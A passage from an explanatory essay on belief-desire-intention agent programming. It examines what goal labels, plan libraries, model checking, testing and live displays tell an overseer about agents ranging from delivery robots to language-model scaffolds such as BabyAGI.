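`+!l(X,Y) : bc(B) & B > 0.2 <- go(0,0); ?l(X,Y).`

When the goal `l(3,4)` arrives, the robot drives to (0,0) as before. The plan then tests for the belief `l(3,4)` and fails, because the sensors report that the robot is at (0,0). If the goal was a step in the delivery plan, the interpreter posts the failure event `-!l(3,4)` instead of going straight on to `drop(parcel)`.

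The result then depends on how the programmer handles that event. When a plan for `-!l(3,4)` finishes, the interpreter removes it together with the failed plan and continues with whatever is underneath. If the failure plan only logged an error, the delivery would therefore continue, and the robot would still drop the parcel at (0,0).

The full pattern has two further plans. One makes the goal succeed at once if the agent already believes `g`, so a robot that is already at (3,4) stays there. The other ends the pursuit as soon as the belief `g` appears, even in the middle of a plan, as happened when the cat found food on the shelf. To make the agent persist, a programmer can add one more line:

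`-!g : true <- !g.`

This pattern posts the goal again after every failure. Hübner and colleagues warn that the interpreter may select the same plan each time and loop. The misdirected robot has only one plan, so it would execute `go(0,0)` repeatedly until its charge fell to 0.2 and the plan no longer applied. A variant of the pattern marks each plan as the agent tries it, so that none runs twice. If the closing test stayed in place, the robot would then make one useless trip and have no plan left to try.

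A preprocessor can generate these plans before the program runs if the programmer encloses the original plans in a directive. For the museum-cleaning robot, the directive `omc("clean(X,Y)", "night", "waste(X,Y)")` contains the goal, the condition for giving up (nightfall) and the reason for having the goal (there is waste at that spot). The directive is a good summary for someone reading the source code, but the running interpreter has only the expanded plans.

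### When an agent may drop a goal

A rule for dropping goals is called a commitment strategy. *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) defines an agent's commitment to its goals by stating the conditions under which it can drop them. Rao and Georgeff formalised three strategies that have become standard, and Sardina and Padgham define them briefly in *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning*. A blindly committed agent drops a goal only when it believes it has achieved it. A single-minded agent also drops a goal it believes to be impossible. An open-minded agent also drops a goal when its reason for having it no longer holds.

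Suppose a robot is on its way to the fridge because its owner has asked for a beer. If it learns that there is no beer in the fridge, a blindly committed robot continues, while a single-minded or open-minded one turns back. If there is beer but the owner no longer wants any, only the open-minded robot turns back. All three kinds of robot would have the same location in the goal slot.

The patterns of Hübner and colleagues implement these strategies with plans triggered by changes in the agent's beliefs. One plan drops the goal and marks it as failed when the agent comes to believe the failure condition. Another drops the goal and marks it as a success when the agent loses the belief that motivated it. So if the owner changes their mind before the robot reaches the fridge, the robot's goal of going there ends "with success". A log of successful goals therefore doesn't establish that the robot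 reached the fridge.

The programming language GOAL, which de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues introduced in *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, has blind commitment as its default. A GOAL agent keeps two databases, a belief base Σ and a goal base Γ, and writes the sentences in both in the same logical language. It may not have a goal that follows from its beliefs. Suppose an action changes the beliefs from Σ to Σ′. The interpreter then removes every goal that the new beliefs entail:

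Γ′ = Γ \ {ψ ∈ Γ | Σ′ ⊨ ψ}

A programmer can override the default with an explicit `drop` action. In GOAL, an overseer can find the agent's goals in one place, whereas in AgentSpeak the goal symbol moves from the event set into the intentions.

The two languages treat conflicting goals differently. Winikoff and colleagues want an agent's goals to be consistent, so a cat with the goals of eating the food on the table and eating the food on the shelf at the same time should recognise the conflict and choose the more important one. De Boer and colleagues require only that each goal be consistent in itself. Their agent may have the goals of being at home and being at the cinema, because it can achieve one after the other. An overseer who finds both in the goal base should not infer that the agent wants to be in two places at once. In the logic of GOAL, where G marks a goal, G(φ ∧ ψ) does not follow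 from Gφ and Gψ.

Commitment becomes more complicated when one goal serves another. Sardina and Padgham describe an agent that wants to quench her thirst and so adopts the subgoal of buying a can of soda. The shop has sold out of soda but has bottled water. Two kinds of agent may respond badly. An AgentSpeak agent may drop the whole intention and stay thirsty. An agent that follows the rule for Goal(s, P, f) may wait indefinitely for a delivery of soda, because it has no soda and does not believe that soda is impossible to get.

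The language CANPLAN2 restarts a subgoal only if doing so gives the agent a plan it can act on now. Otherwise the subgoal counts as blocked, and the agent may try another plan for the parent goal, such as buying water to quench its thirst. This improves the agent's behaviour but makes the entry for the soda goal less informative. The entry can now disappear when neither its success condition nor its failure condition is true, because of an alternative that appears only in the plans for quenching thirst.

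Sardina and Padgham prove that if an agent starts with no goal that it believes to be achieved or impossible, it will have no such goal after any cycle of the interpreter. An overseer who finds `l(3,4)` among the active goals can therefore conclude that the robot does not believe it is at (3,4).

### The conditions are about beliefs

That conclusion concerns the robot's belief about its location. Suppose again that its position sensor reads two metres too far east, and that coordinates are in metres. As the robot approaches (3,4) from the west, it comes to believe `l(3,4)` when it is only at (1,4). The pattern's extra plan then ends the pursuit, and the interpreter records a success.

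The original one-line program might have done better. If `go` measures distance by counting wheel turns, it would have taken the robot to the right place without consulting the faulty sensor. A success condition removes errors caused by plans that end in the wrong place, but it makes the agent depend on whatever produces the belief.

The belief that satisfies a goal need not come from perception. In the sample program for the cat, the plan for jumping ends by deleting the belief about the old location and adding one about the new location. The formal rules assume that actions always succeed, though Winikoff and colleagues note that a check would be easy to add. Without that check, a cat that slipped off the edge of the table would believe it was on the table with the food, and `atfood` would be true.

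In the same program, the goal of reaching food sits under the goal of no longer being hungry, whose success condition is `not(hungry)`. The plan for eating deletes the belief `hungry` after the cat has eaten. An interpreter that compares s with the agent's beliefs would also count the goal as achieved if a plan only deleted `hungry` and the cat ate nothing.

Winikoff and colleagues make the same assumption explicit in their proof that the interpreter's rules produce the sequences of states their definition of a goal requires. The proof assumes that something follows from the agent's beliefs exactly when it is true in the world.

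The symbols in s may also not mean what their names suggest. The museum robot has the maintenance goal `battery_charged`, which records a purpose that an ordinary reactive plan would leave unstated. Two lines of code determine when the robot has this belief. One deletes it when the charge falls below 20%, and the other adds it when the charge reaches 100%. At 60%, the robot therefore believes `battery_charged` if it has been working since its last full charge, but not if it is recharging. A reader going by the name alone would expect the same belief in both cases.

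Success conditions pass the renaming test, just as the goal symbols did, so an overseer who wants to know what s describes has to trace it to the sensors or to the plans that edit the belief. This is still an improvement on the bare goal symbol, because the overseer can now ask a definite question (under what circumstances does the agent believe s?) and find the answer in the code.

### Stopping and steering

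If the sensors work and s means what it appears to mean, the next question is how much s contributes to getting the agent there.

Nothing in Goal(s, P, f) connects P to s. Winikoff and colleagues describe each plan as "designed to achieve s", but the design is the programmer's job, and the interpreter would accept any other plans. Take a robot with this goal, where `flat` means that the battery is empty:

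Goal(l(3,4), {true : go(0,0)}, flat)

The robot drives to (0,0), believes neither condition, and starts again. If someone pushes it aside, it returns to (0,0). This recovery is evidence that the robot is organised around reaching (0,0). The success condition makes a difference only if someone carries the robot to (3,4), where it stops trying to leave. Replacing s with `l(7,1)` would change where someone has to carry the robot to make it stop, but nothing else about its movements.

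In this construct, s is a stopping rule, and P determines what happens until the pursuit ends. Sardina and Padgham acknowledge that this creates a problem for their own language. Their restart rule assumes that there is good reason to expect a plan to work when its context condition holds. If an agent always has plans that it can execute but that never achieve the goal, it will keep trying them.

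A stopping rule can still do much to determine where an agent ends up if the plans vary enough. Suppose a robot wanders at random and stops when it believes `l(3,4)`. In a building of modest size, it will almost certainly end up at (3,4), even though none of its plans mention the place. It would also end up there if we replaced the random walk with a systematic search of every corridor or a direct route. Unlike the one-line program, this agent passes the plan replacement test for any plans that eventually get it to (3,4), because the success condition keeps it from stopping in the wrong place.

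A success condition does not restrict how an agent reaches its goal. Two delivery robots may have the same success condition s and failure condition f, yet one may wait at a locked door while the other goes through the fire exit and sets off the alarm. Both will stop at (3,4). The choice of plan can also affect another goal, as in Winikoff and colleagues' example of a cat that wants to eat and to scratch the table. There is food on the table and on a shelf. The cat can do both things at the table, but its goals compete if it chooses the shelf. The success condition for eating is the same either way, so finding such a conflict requires searching the plans for the subgoals that they may or must involve.

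GOAL gives the listed goal more work to do, because a GOAL agent consults its goals before each action. Its program consists of rules that combine conditions on beliefs and goals with an action. De Boer and colleagues demonstrate this with an agent that buys books online for its user. One of the rules is:

B(current_website(Am.com)) ∧ ¬B(in_cart(book)) ∧ G(bought(book)) → do(search(book))

If the agent believes that it is on the bookshop's main page and that the book is not yet in its cart, and has the goal of having bought the book, it may search for the book. Under other rules, it goes to the shop, puts the book in the cart and pays. According to the researchers, the goal condition in a rule indicates what the action is good for, though the action need not achieve the goal by itself.

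The agent does well on the slot replacement test. If someone replaces the title in the goal `bought(The Intentional Stance)`, the agent looks for the new book from its next action onwards. In AgentSpeak, by contrast, editing the label after the interpreter had chosen a plan did not change the robot's destination. But if the agent had already put *The Intentional Stance* in the cart, the user would receive both books, because the agent has no rule for removing the first one and its payment action pays for everything in the cart.

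The test also has a narrow range. If someone enters the goal `borrowed(The Intentional Stance)`, the agent does nothing, because it has no rule about borrowing. A goal directs the agent only where a programmer has specified which actions serve it. That link depends on the programmer's judgement as much as the choice of trigger for an AgentSpeak plan does.

### Handing the goal to a planner

When P fails, an agent could in principle use s to work out a new plan. Winikoff and colleagues mention this as future work. Planning goals in CANPLAN2 are a step toward it. Sardina and Padgham distinguish these from event goals (the ordinary AgentSpeak kind) and from declarative goals. A planning goal has the form Plan(P). Before the agent acts, a planner looks for a way to carry out the program P from beginning to end. If it finds one, the agent takes the first step, and the planner then checks what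 remains in the same way. If there is none, the goal fails.

To look ahead, the planner needs a model of what actions do. CANPLAN2 has a library that gives each type of action a precondition, a list of beliefs that the action makes false and a list of beliefs that it makes true. The entry for `go(X,Y)` might require a charged battery, delete the belief about the robot's current position and add `l(X,Y)`. The planner predicts the result of a course of action by applying these changes to a copy of the agent's beliefs, one action after another.

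The program P can itself contain a success condition. Suppose the robot has an event `travel` with three plans, whose bodies are `go(3,4)`, `go(7,1)` and `go(0,0)`, and compare two ways of writing its goal:

Goal(l(3,4), !travel, flat)

Plan(Goal(l(3,4), !travel, flat))

In the first version, the robot picks any of the three plans. It may visit (7,1), find that it does not believe `l(3,4)`, and pick again, perhaps choosing the same plan a second time, until it happens to go to (3,4). In the second version, the planner must find actions that complete the inner goal, which is complete only when `l(3,4)` is true in the predicted beliefs. Of the three plans, only `go(3,4)` achieves this, so the robot goes straight there.

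If we change only the success condition, setting s to `l(7,1)`, the robot drives to (7,1), even though the event is still called `travel` and the plans are the same. If the misdirected robot has only `go(0,0)` in its library, the planner now predicts that this plan would end in `l(0,0)` and finds no solution, so the goal fails before the robot moves. Here the declared state does generate behaviour, and an overseer can predict the destination from the label without checking where each plan leads.

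The planner is hierarchical, meaning it chooses and combines plans from the programmer's library rather than assembling actions freely. With the three plans above, `l(5,5)` has no solution, even though the single action `go(5,5)` would take the robot there. A planner that worked directly from the action descriptions would find that action, but it would have many more combinations to search.

In both cases, the label guides the agent only as well as the action descriptions match the world. Suppose a worn motor always stops the robot a metre short of its destination. The planner still predicts that `go(3,4)` leads to `l(3,4)`. CANPLAN2 uses the same descriptions to update the agent's beliefs after it acts, so the interpreter adds the belief `l(3,4)` even though the robot is a metre away. A working position sensor would correct the belief in time, because the interpreter takes in sensor readings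 before it reviews the agent's goals. Without one, the robot would treat its goal as achieved and drop it.

An incomplete model causes a different problem. The descriptions contain only the effects that somebody thought worth including. If they omit wet floors, the planner has no basis for choosing a dry corridor over a freshly mopped one. Both routes end in `l(3,4)`, so the robot may leave tracks across the clean floor and still achieve its goal.

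## What an overseer can learn from the goals and plans together

An overseer of a BDI agent can read the plan library as well as the goal slot, which is more than a language model allows. Suppose the parcel robot has the goal of getting a parcel to an upstairs office, and its library contains two plans for this:

| Plan | Context condition | Subgoals, in order |
|---|---|---|
| Lift | The lift is working | Hold the parcel; be in the lift; be at the office |
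| Stairs | The battery is above 0.5 | Hold the parcel; have the stairwell door open; be at the office |

Whichever plan the interpreter picks, the robot will aim to hold the parcel and then to be at the office. Depending on the plan, it may also aim to have the stairwell door open. The delivery goal's label includes none of this, but a short calculation can extract it from a plan library of any size.

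### Subgoals that must or may arise

Winikoff and colleagues define the necessary subgoals of a piece of program, written sgₙ, with four rules:

- sgₙ(a) = ∅, for an action a
- sgₙ(P₁; P₂) = sgₙ(P₁) ∪ sgₙ(P₂)
- sgₙ({C₁ : P₁, …, Cₘ : Pₘ}) = sgₙ(P₁) ∩ … ∩ sgₙ(Pₘ)
- sgₙ(Goal(s, P, f)) = {Goal(s, P, f)} ∪ sgₙ(P)

An action adds no subgoals, and a sequence adds the subgoals of both its parts. When the agent can choose between plans, only the subgoals that all the plans share are necessary. The fourth rule adds the goal itself. The possible subgoals, sgₚ, follow the same rules with a union in place of the intersection, so a subgoal is possible if any plan contains it.

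For the delivery, the necessary subgoals are the delivery itself, holding the parcel and being at the office. The possible subgoals also include being in the lift and having the stairwell door open. Suppose the programmer adds a third plan, in which the robot picks up the parcel and hands it to another robot at the foot of the stairs. Being at the office is then no longer necessary, even though the delivery goal and the two older plans are unchanged. A new plan for an existing goal can never add necessary subgoals or remove possible ones, so it can reduce what an overseer can say for certain about how the agent will reach that goal.

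The sets of necessary and possible subgoals help most when an agent has several goals. Winikoff and colleagues call two goals necessarily consistent if no possible subgoal of one conflicts with any possible subgoal of the other, and necessarily inconsistent if a necessary subgoal of one conflicts with a necessary subgoal of the other. If the robot must also keep the stairwell door shut, this conflicts only with a possible subgoal of the delivery, and the robot can satisfy both goals by taking the lift. If it must stay on the ground floor, it can't make the delivery with either of the original two plans, but it can with the handover plan.

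Comparing subgoals in pairs doesn't work for resources. In the researchers' example, an agent has 50 units of energy. A new goal needs 20, and an existing goal has two necessary subgoals that need 25 each. The new goal fits alongside either subgoal, but all three together need 70 units, so the agent has to compare the total requirement with the energy it has.

The agent may never pursue a subgoal labelled "necessary". The robot, for example, will never aim to be at the office if it fails to pick up the parcel, or if a colleague has already delivered it. The rules also leave out context conditions, so being in the lift remains a possible subgoal for as long as the plan is in the library, even if the building's owners took out the lift years ago.

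The first rule creates a more serious limitation, because actions contribute nothing to either set. Changing `go(3,4)` to `go(0,0)` in the plan for reaching the office, for example, leaves both sets unchanged. The sets reliably list the labels that the agent will or may adopt, but each label could be as misleading as the one the overseer started with.

### Checking every run of the program

An overseer has to consider the program's possible runs to take account of conditions, failures and the effects of actions. Model checking explores all these runs automatically and tests a logical property against each. Dennis and colleagues apply it to BDI programs. Their checker takes the agent's actual program, a list of the perceptions and messages that might reach it, and the property to test. The program runs on a modified Java virtual machine that can go back to any point where events might have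 turned out differently and try the alternative.

The properties combine the temporal operators □ (always) and ◇ (at some point) with operators that refer to the agent's data structures:

| Formula | True when |
|---|---|
| B f | f follows from the agent's beliefs |
| G f | f is in the agent's set of goals |
| I f | f is in the set of goals and the agent has selected a plan for it |
| A f | f was the last action to change the environment, and this agent took it |

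Their simplest example is a robot that searches a three-by-three grid for a person buried in rubble. Each time the robot asks for perceptions, the checker tries both possibilities, that it sees a person and that it doesn't. The researchers verified this property:

□(B can_leave → (B found ∨ B area_empty))

Verification showed that the robot never believes it can leave unless it believes that it has found the person or that the area is empty. It also showed that a robot that never believes it sees a person will eventually believe it has been in every square. This second result doesn't guarantee a thorough search, because the plan for moving to a square adds the belief that the robot is there just before it sends the command to the motors. The property would therefore hold even for a robot that could not move.

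Dennis and colleagues recognize this gap. To prove that the robot really finds the person, they add three premises: the sensors are accurate, the motors work, and the person stays still. The proof fails without the last premise because the person could always be in another square.

A second robot clears the rubble. They could not verify that it would ever believe the person was free, because its sensors might never report that the rubble was gone. The guarantee they verified instead is about what the robot tries to do. Once it believes it knows where the person is, it will eventually either intend to free them or believe that they are free.

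The method deliberately checks the agent's choices. A conventional safety check tries to establish that nothing bad ever happens (□¬bad). Dennis and colleagues instead check □B¬bad, which they read as "the agent never believes that something bad happens". They argue that nobody can model the real world exhaustively, and that attempts to do so hide assumptions deep in the model, where users may not find them. If an agent replaces a pilot, it is also useful to know whether it would make the same decisions given the same information.

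This is a reasonable division of labour, but the overseer then depends on the agent having accurate beliefs about what matters. A robot with no concept of a wet floor can track mud across one every day without ever believing that anything bad has happened. If its position sensor reads two metres too far east, it can pass every check on its beliefs about arriving and still stop in the wrong place.

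In the misdirected robot, by contrast, the fault is in the program. While the robot drives to (0,0), the checker evaluates `I l(3,4)` as true because the robot has that label among its goals and has selected a plan for it. An overseer who checked only intentions would miss the fault, but they could find it by checking the goal and the plans together, with an assumption about what each action achieves. They could assume that whenever the robot executes `go(X,Y)`, it eventually believes `l(X,Y)`, and then check whether the goal `l(3,4)` always leads to the belief `l(3,4)`. With a charged battery and nothing else to do, the original robot passes this check and the misdirected one fails.

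### A satellite that had already passed its tests

Dennis and colleagues also checked a program that was not written with verification in mind. The program controls a satellite in low Earth orbit, which a ground station can communicate with for only 5 to 15 minutes per pass. The satellite has to take up its position in a formation and, if a fuel line breaks, switch the affected thruster to a second line.

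The agent program never receives raw readings such as a fuel pressure of 65.3. A separate layer converts them into beliefs such as "thruster x is broken". The researchers could therefore read the possible inputs from that layer's code. They made the simplifying assumption that reasoning takes no time, so new information arrives only when the agent acts. These are three of their results, from a laptop with a dual-core processor:

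| What the agent eventually believes | What may break | States explored | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is holding its position | Nothing | 33 | 10 s |
| It is holding its position, or a thruster is broken | Any of three thrusters | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| It is holding its position | Thruster x, always repairably | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |

Each result depends on stated assumptions. The first assumes that the agent always receives a route when it asks for one, and that after following the route it eventually believes it has arrived. The third also assumes that switching fuel lines works. The researchers wanted to extend the third result to the other two thrusters, but the checker could not build the necessary structure in a reasonable time.

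Model checking found situations that the plans did not handle, even though the team had already tested the software on physical models and in simulation, where a "gremlin" program inserted hardware faults. For example, a thruster might break after the agent had aborted its manoeuvre, or break again after a successful repair. The team wrote extra plans for these cases. An overseer who read the original plans one at a time could easily have missed these gaps, because no single plan was wrong.

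Yadav and Sardina's logic covers what an agent can bring about and includes a model of the world. In their gold-mining game, a plan has the form φ[α]ψ, which means that if the agent believes φ and wants ψ, it may take action α. A run counts as rational for an agent if each of the agent's actions follows one of its plans, with φ true and ψ still among its unachieved goals. The overseer can then check whether the players could win using any legal moves, and whether they can win by following their plans. If only the first is true, the task is feasible but the agents lack the know-how or the motivation.

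Yadav and Sardina's definition of rationality assumes that the programmer is right that α helps to bring about ψ. If a plan for delivering the gold moves the player away from the depot, following it still counts as rational. An overseer can find the mistake by using the logic to work out where the moves lead, but this requires the overseer to supply a model of the world. Yadav and Sardina keep the reasoning manageable by limiting each plan to a single action.

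### How many ways a goal can play out

A more familiar way to find out what a program does is to run it many times. In *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems*, Winikoff and Cranefield (2014) calculated how many runs this would take. They represent a program as a goal-plan tree, in which each goal branches into the plans that could achieve it, and each plan branches into its subgoals. A goal is achieved if one of its plans succeeds, but a plan succeeds only if all its subgoals are achieved.

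In their simplest trees, every goal has j applicable plans and every plan above the bottom level has k subgoals. The depth d is the number of layers of goals. If no action ever fails, a single run pursues 1 + k + k² + … + k^(d−1) goals and chooses one of j plans for each, so the number of possible runs is

N = j^(1 + k + k² + … + k^(d−1)).

With two plans per goal, two subgoals per plan and three layers, a run pursues seven goals, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possibilities.

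BDI agents usually try another plan when one fails, and this increases the number enormously. Take a goal with two plans, each consisting of one action, a or b. Without retries it can succeed in two ways. With retries it can succeed in four: a works, b works, a fails and then b works, or b fails and then a works. If each plan can succeed in s ways and fail in f ways, the goal can succeed in 2s + 2fs ways. Applying this formula layer by layer, with one action before, between and after the subgoals of each plan, gives:

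| Layers of goals | Goals in the tree | Successful runs, no retries | Successful runs, with retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 21 | 128 | 6,332,669,231,104 |

The last tree has only 62 actions but about 18 trillion runs in which the top goal fails. An ordinary program of 62 statements, without loops or error handling, has at most about 7 billion paths.

Retries also make these agents robust. Winikoff and Cranefield consider a tree with four layers, three plans per goal and three subgoals per plan, in which each action has a 5% chance of failing. The top goal fails 98% of the time without retries and 0.86% of the time with them. This makes the failures harder to study, because there are many kinds and they rarely happen.

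Real programs are less regular than these trees, and the researchers concede that their analysis is somewhat pessimistic, so they also analysed a business-process system built at Daimler, with 57 goals. It has 294,912 successful runs without retries and between about 10¹² and 3 × 10²⁰ with them, depending on how many actions each plan contains. They conclude that testing a whole BDI system is not feasible. They thought formal methods were a promising supplement to testing, but noted that model checking was still limited to quite small systems. This is consistent with the satellite example, which took more than an hour to check.

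How much this matters depends on what the overseer wants to know. Many of the runs differ only in the order in which the agent tries its plans. An overseer who wants to know whether the robot is trying to deliver the parcel can ignore the difference between "lift, then stairs" and "stairs, then lift". Winikoff and Cranefield count them separately because an agent's history can affect what happens next. For example, a robot that has climbed halfway up the stairs may not have enough charge left to finish by another route.

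They also call a run "successful" whenever its plans finish without failing. They give the example of a traffic controller that achieves its goal by turning every light at a junction green. An overseer testing this controller would need their own standard of correct behaviour, because its record of success would not reveal the problem.

*BDI Agent Testability Revisited* (Winikoff, 2017) repeats the analysis but requires only that the tests take every branch in the program at least once, not that they cover every combination of branches. For the tree with 21 goals, 141 tests are enough. This might satisfy an overseer looking for a plan that goes to the wrong place, because each plan runs at least once. The tests could still miss a fault that appears only after a particular sequence of failures, as with the satellite's thruster that broke a second time. Winikoff describes branch coverage as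 a minimal requirement and thinks there is a case for covering every combination in systems whose history matters.

The later paper also finds that the gap between BDI programs and ordinary programs is much smaller for branch coverage than for complete paths. An ordinary program as large as the 21-goal tree, with a realistic amount of error handling, needs up to 122 tests to cover its branches, while the BDI program needs 141. The BDI program needs more tests in three of the four cases, but in the fourth it needs 1,585 and the ordinary program needs 6,940. Disabling retries, which greatly reduced the number of paths, makes little difference to the number of tests needed for branch coverage.

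### What people understand from a display

People who work near a robot might benefit from seeing its goals and plans as it runs, even though few of them will run a model checker on it. Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017), in *Improving robot transparency*, tested this on people with no special knowledge of the robot. Adding a simple live display of the robot's decision making substantially improved observers' understanding of its behaviour in two experiments, one in which they watched a video online and one in which they watched the robot directly.

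A screen is not always practical, so Wortham and Rogers, in *The Muttering Robot*, had a robot announce aloud which behaviour it was selecting. In their initial experiments, people who heard the announcements understood the robot significantly better, and the improvement was comparable to that from the visual display. Hearing the robot's choices therefore seems to help even without a diagram.

These displays show what the robot is doing now. Explaining why it acted requires selecting from its beliefs, goals and plans, and it is less obvious which to select. Broekens, Harbers and colleagues, in *User Evaluated Explainable BDI Agents*, point out that one can derive an explanation directly from the agent's reasoning, without extra information, but that the quality of the explanation is then in question. An explanation of why the robot is in the lift could refer to the delivery, the belief that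 the lift is working, or the next step in its plan. The program contains all three, but a listener may want only one.

Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023), in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, surveyed people about explanations built from an agent's beliefs, desires and "valuings", meaning what it treats as important. Participants were particularly likely to prefer explanations that included valuings, and there was evidence that explanations citing a single factor were too short. Similarly, in the delivery example, the goal and the state of the lift explain why the robot could take the lift, but not why it preferred the lift if the stairs were also available. In AgentSpeak, that preference is in the plan selection function, which a display of goals and beliefs would leave out.

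The survey measured which explanations people like, and people can like an explanation that doesn't help them predict anything. The robot experiments are closer to what an overseer needs because they assessed understanding. But the usefulness of a display in words depends on the names in the program. If the program called every goal and plan by a code such as `g17`, a newcomer would probably learn very little from the display. If the display showed "going to (3,4)" while the plan contained `go(0,0)`, a newcomer would understand the robot less well than someone with no display, at least until the robot arrived.

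## When a language model takes the place of written plans

In the programs described so far, a person wrote the plans in advance, so an overseer who found the goal's name unhelpful could read the plans instead. An agent built on a language model usually stores its goal as an English sentence, which is a much better label than `l(3,4)`, but nobody has written down what the agent will do in response to that sentence.

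### One cycle of a scaffold

BabyAGI, a short program that Yohei Nakajima released in 2023, shows how little a scaffold needs to contain. The user supplies an objective and a first task, and from then on the program keeps a list of tasks. Suppose the objective is "Organise a Valentine's Day party" and the list currently starts with "Choose a venue". One cycle of the original version goes roughly as follows:

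1. The program takes "Choose a venue" off the front of the list.
2. It retrieves a few results of earlier tasks from a database.
3. It assembles a prompt from the objective, these results and the task, and sends it to the model.
4. The model replies, perhaps recommending the village hall, and the program saves the reply in the database.
5. The program sends a second prompt, with the objective, the new result and the remaining tasks, and asks for further tasks. The model might add "Ask whether the hall allows candles".
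6. A third prompt asks the model to put the list in order, given the objective. The program then starts again at step 1.

In this version, the agent's only actions are pieces of text. Other scaffolds turn the reply into a command, as in the trading simulation.

Some scaffolds store much more. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* describes the agents that Park and colleagues built for Smallville, a simulated town. Each agent starts with a written backstory that includes its goals, and the program records everything the agent observes as sentences in a "memory stream". The stream soon becomes too long to use whole, so the model scores memories for importance and picks out the relevant ones. It uses these to write a plan for the day, which it can revise as things happen. One resident, Sam Moore, woke up with the goal of running in a local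 election and spent the day asking people for their votes.

### What does the work of the plan library

The code in BabyAGI only moves text around. It contains no entry that pairs parties with venues or guest lists. The jobs that the robot's plans and selection functions did have mostly gone to the model:

| Job | Parcel robot | BabyAGI | What an overseer can read in BabyAGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store the goal | The event `+!l(3,4)` | The objective | All of it |
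| Break the goal into steps | Plan bodies | The model's reply when asked for new tasks | The tasks, once the model has written them |
| Fit the steps to the circumstances | Context conditions | The model's response to the whole prompt | The prompt, but not which parts of it will matter |
| Choose what to do next | Selection functions | The model's ordering of the list | The new order |
| Recognise success | A test such as `?l(X,Y)`, if someone adds it | Nothing; the program runs until someone stops it | Nothing |

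The model's trained dispositions, its tendencies to respond to text in certain ways, replace the plan library. In *Contemporary Agent Technology*, Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025) call the knowledge behind these dispositions "a big black box".

The robot's context condition refers only to the battery, so an overseer knows that the weather can't affect whether the plan applies. In BabyAGI, any sentence in the prompt might matter. If a saved result mentions that a guest is allergic to flowers, the model may or may not leave roses off the list. The overseer can read that sentence but can't look up what difference it will make. They also can't calculate the party's necessary and possible subgoals, as they could for the parcel delivery, because that calculation needs a library of written plans.

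Faults are also harder to correct. If an AgentSpeak agent has a bad plan, someone can delete it. Bădică and colleagues point out that a language model has no proper equivalent of telling a knowledge base a new fact. Putting the fact in the prompt works only while it stays there, and retraining the model is expensive and may change a great deal else.

Slot replacement is easy in BabyAGI, but its result is hard to predict. If someone changes the objective to "Organise a funeral" mid-run, the task list still contains the candles and the roses, and the database still holds the old results. The next prompt will combine the new objective with an old task. The code does not determine which of the two prevails. The next section covers experiments on this kind of conflict.

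There is some evidence that the model matters more than the scaffold. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) gave agents planning problems in plain language and checked every action against a formal model that the agents could not see. Across 1,800 runs with four models, six ways of prompting and three agent architectures, success varied more between models than between prompts or architectures. The best combination solved 78% of the solvable problems when it only had to write a plan, and 40% when it had to act step by step. At least one of the models, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, was small and already old, so these percentages are a poor guide to what the best current agents can do.

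The same experiments included problems with no solution, which the systems recognised in fewer than 10% of runs. The parcel robot, by contrast, does nothing when it has no plan for a goal. A language model can nearly always produce text that looks like a next step, so the fact that an agent is acting on a goal is weaker evidence that it has a way to reach it.

### A BDI interpreter that asks for plans

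One response is to let the model write plans but have a BDI interpreter execute them. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) surveys 62 systems that use machine learning for planning in broadly BDI agents. Machine learning generates the plans in 51 of them, but only a few of those 51 produce plans in a rigorous symbolic format. *Dynamic plan generation with LLMs: automatic execution of abstract BDI-agent goals* (Schulz and Jander, 2025) presents one of the few.

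Ciatto, Aguzzi and colleagues extended AgentSpeak in this way in *Exploiting GenAI for Plan Generation in BDI Agents*. Their test agent starts on a grid with obstacles, where it can't see its home. It has the goal `reach(home)` but no plan for reaching anything. An ordinary interpreter would record a failure, but theirs sends a prompt to a language model and adds the plans in the reply to the agent's library.

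The researchers give an example of what a good reply would contain. One plan covers the case where the object is already in the agent's cell, and does nothing. Another covers the case where the object is in a neighbouring cell, and moves there. The third is for when the agent can't see the object:

`+!reach(Obj) : ¬there_is(Obj, _) <- ?random_free_dir(Dir); move(Dir); !reach(Obj).`

The agent picks a free direction at random, moves, and tries again. It has no plan for the new goal `random_free_dir` either, so the interpreter queries the model a second time. The model may introduce new goals and beliefs but not new actions, because the agent could not carry them out.

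The planner in CANPLAN2 needed a list of what each action requires and changes. Ciatto and colleagues wanted to avoid such lists, which take a lot of work to write and are often unavailable. They observe that BDI programmers tend to choose meaningful names, and propose that a language model can use the ordinary meanings of names such as `reach`, `home` and `move`. Because programmers may not choose good names, the researchers also extended the language so that a programmer can attach an English description to any goal, belief or action, for example to explain that `obstacle(north)` means there is an obstacle to the north.

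They ran each of four models five times. GPT-4.1 got the agent home in all five runs, Claude 3.7 in three, DeepSeek V3 in two and Gemini 2.5 Pro in one. Five runs are too few to rank the models, and all four have since been superseded. But the experiment is a plan replacement test, because the goal, the descriptions and the interpreter stayed the same throughout. The label did not by itself ensure that the agent had a way home. Following the descriptions did not ensure success either. GPT-4.1 used an existing goal in a way that did not fit its description about once per run and still succeeded every time, whereas Gemini never did this and succeeded only once.

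This design is easier to oversee than BabyAGI. The model's dispositions shape the plan, but the plan is stored in the library in AgentSpeak, and the interpreter executes it like any other. An overseer can read it or run a model checker on it before it is executed. The overseer has to check at the right time, because the library may have gained new plans since the last reading. Ciatto and colleagues leave automatic checking of new plans to future work.

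New plans may also come from another agent's experience. In *A Self-Aware BDI Agent for LLM-Driven Reasoning*, Lawton, Sacharny and Henderson (2026) start other agents with the plan library that one agent has built up, which transfers knowledge without retraining the model. They tested this with a small model on 53 questions from GAIA, a set of problems for AI assistants. In a single pass, agents answered 9.4% of the questions correctly with or without the inherited plans, though the researchers judged that the plans improved the structure of the reasoning. Two such agents with the same goal and the same model could therefore approach a question differently.

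### Plans in controlled English

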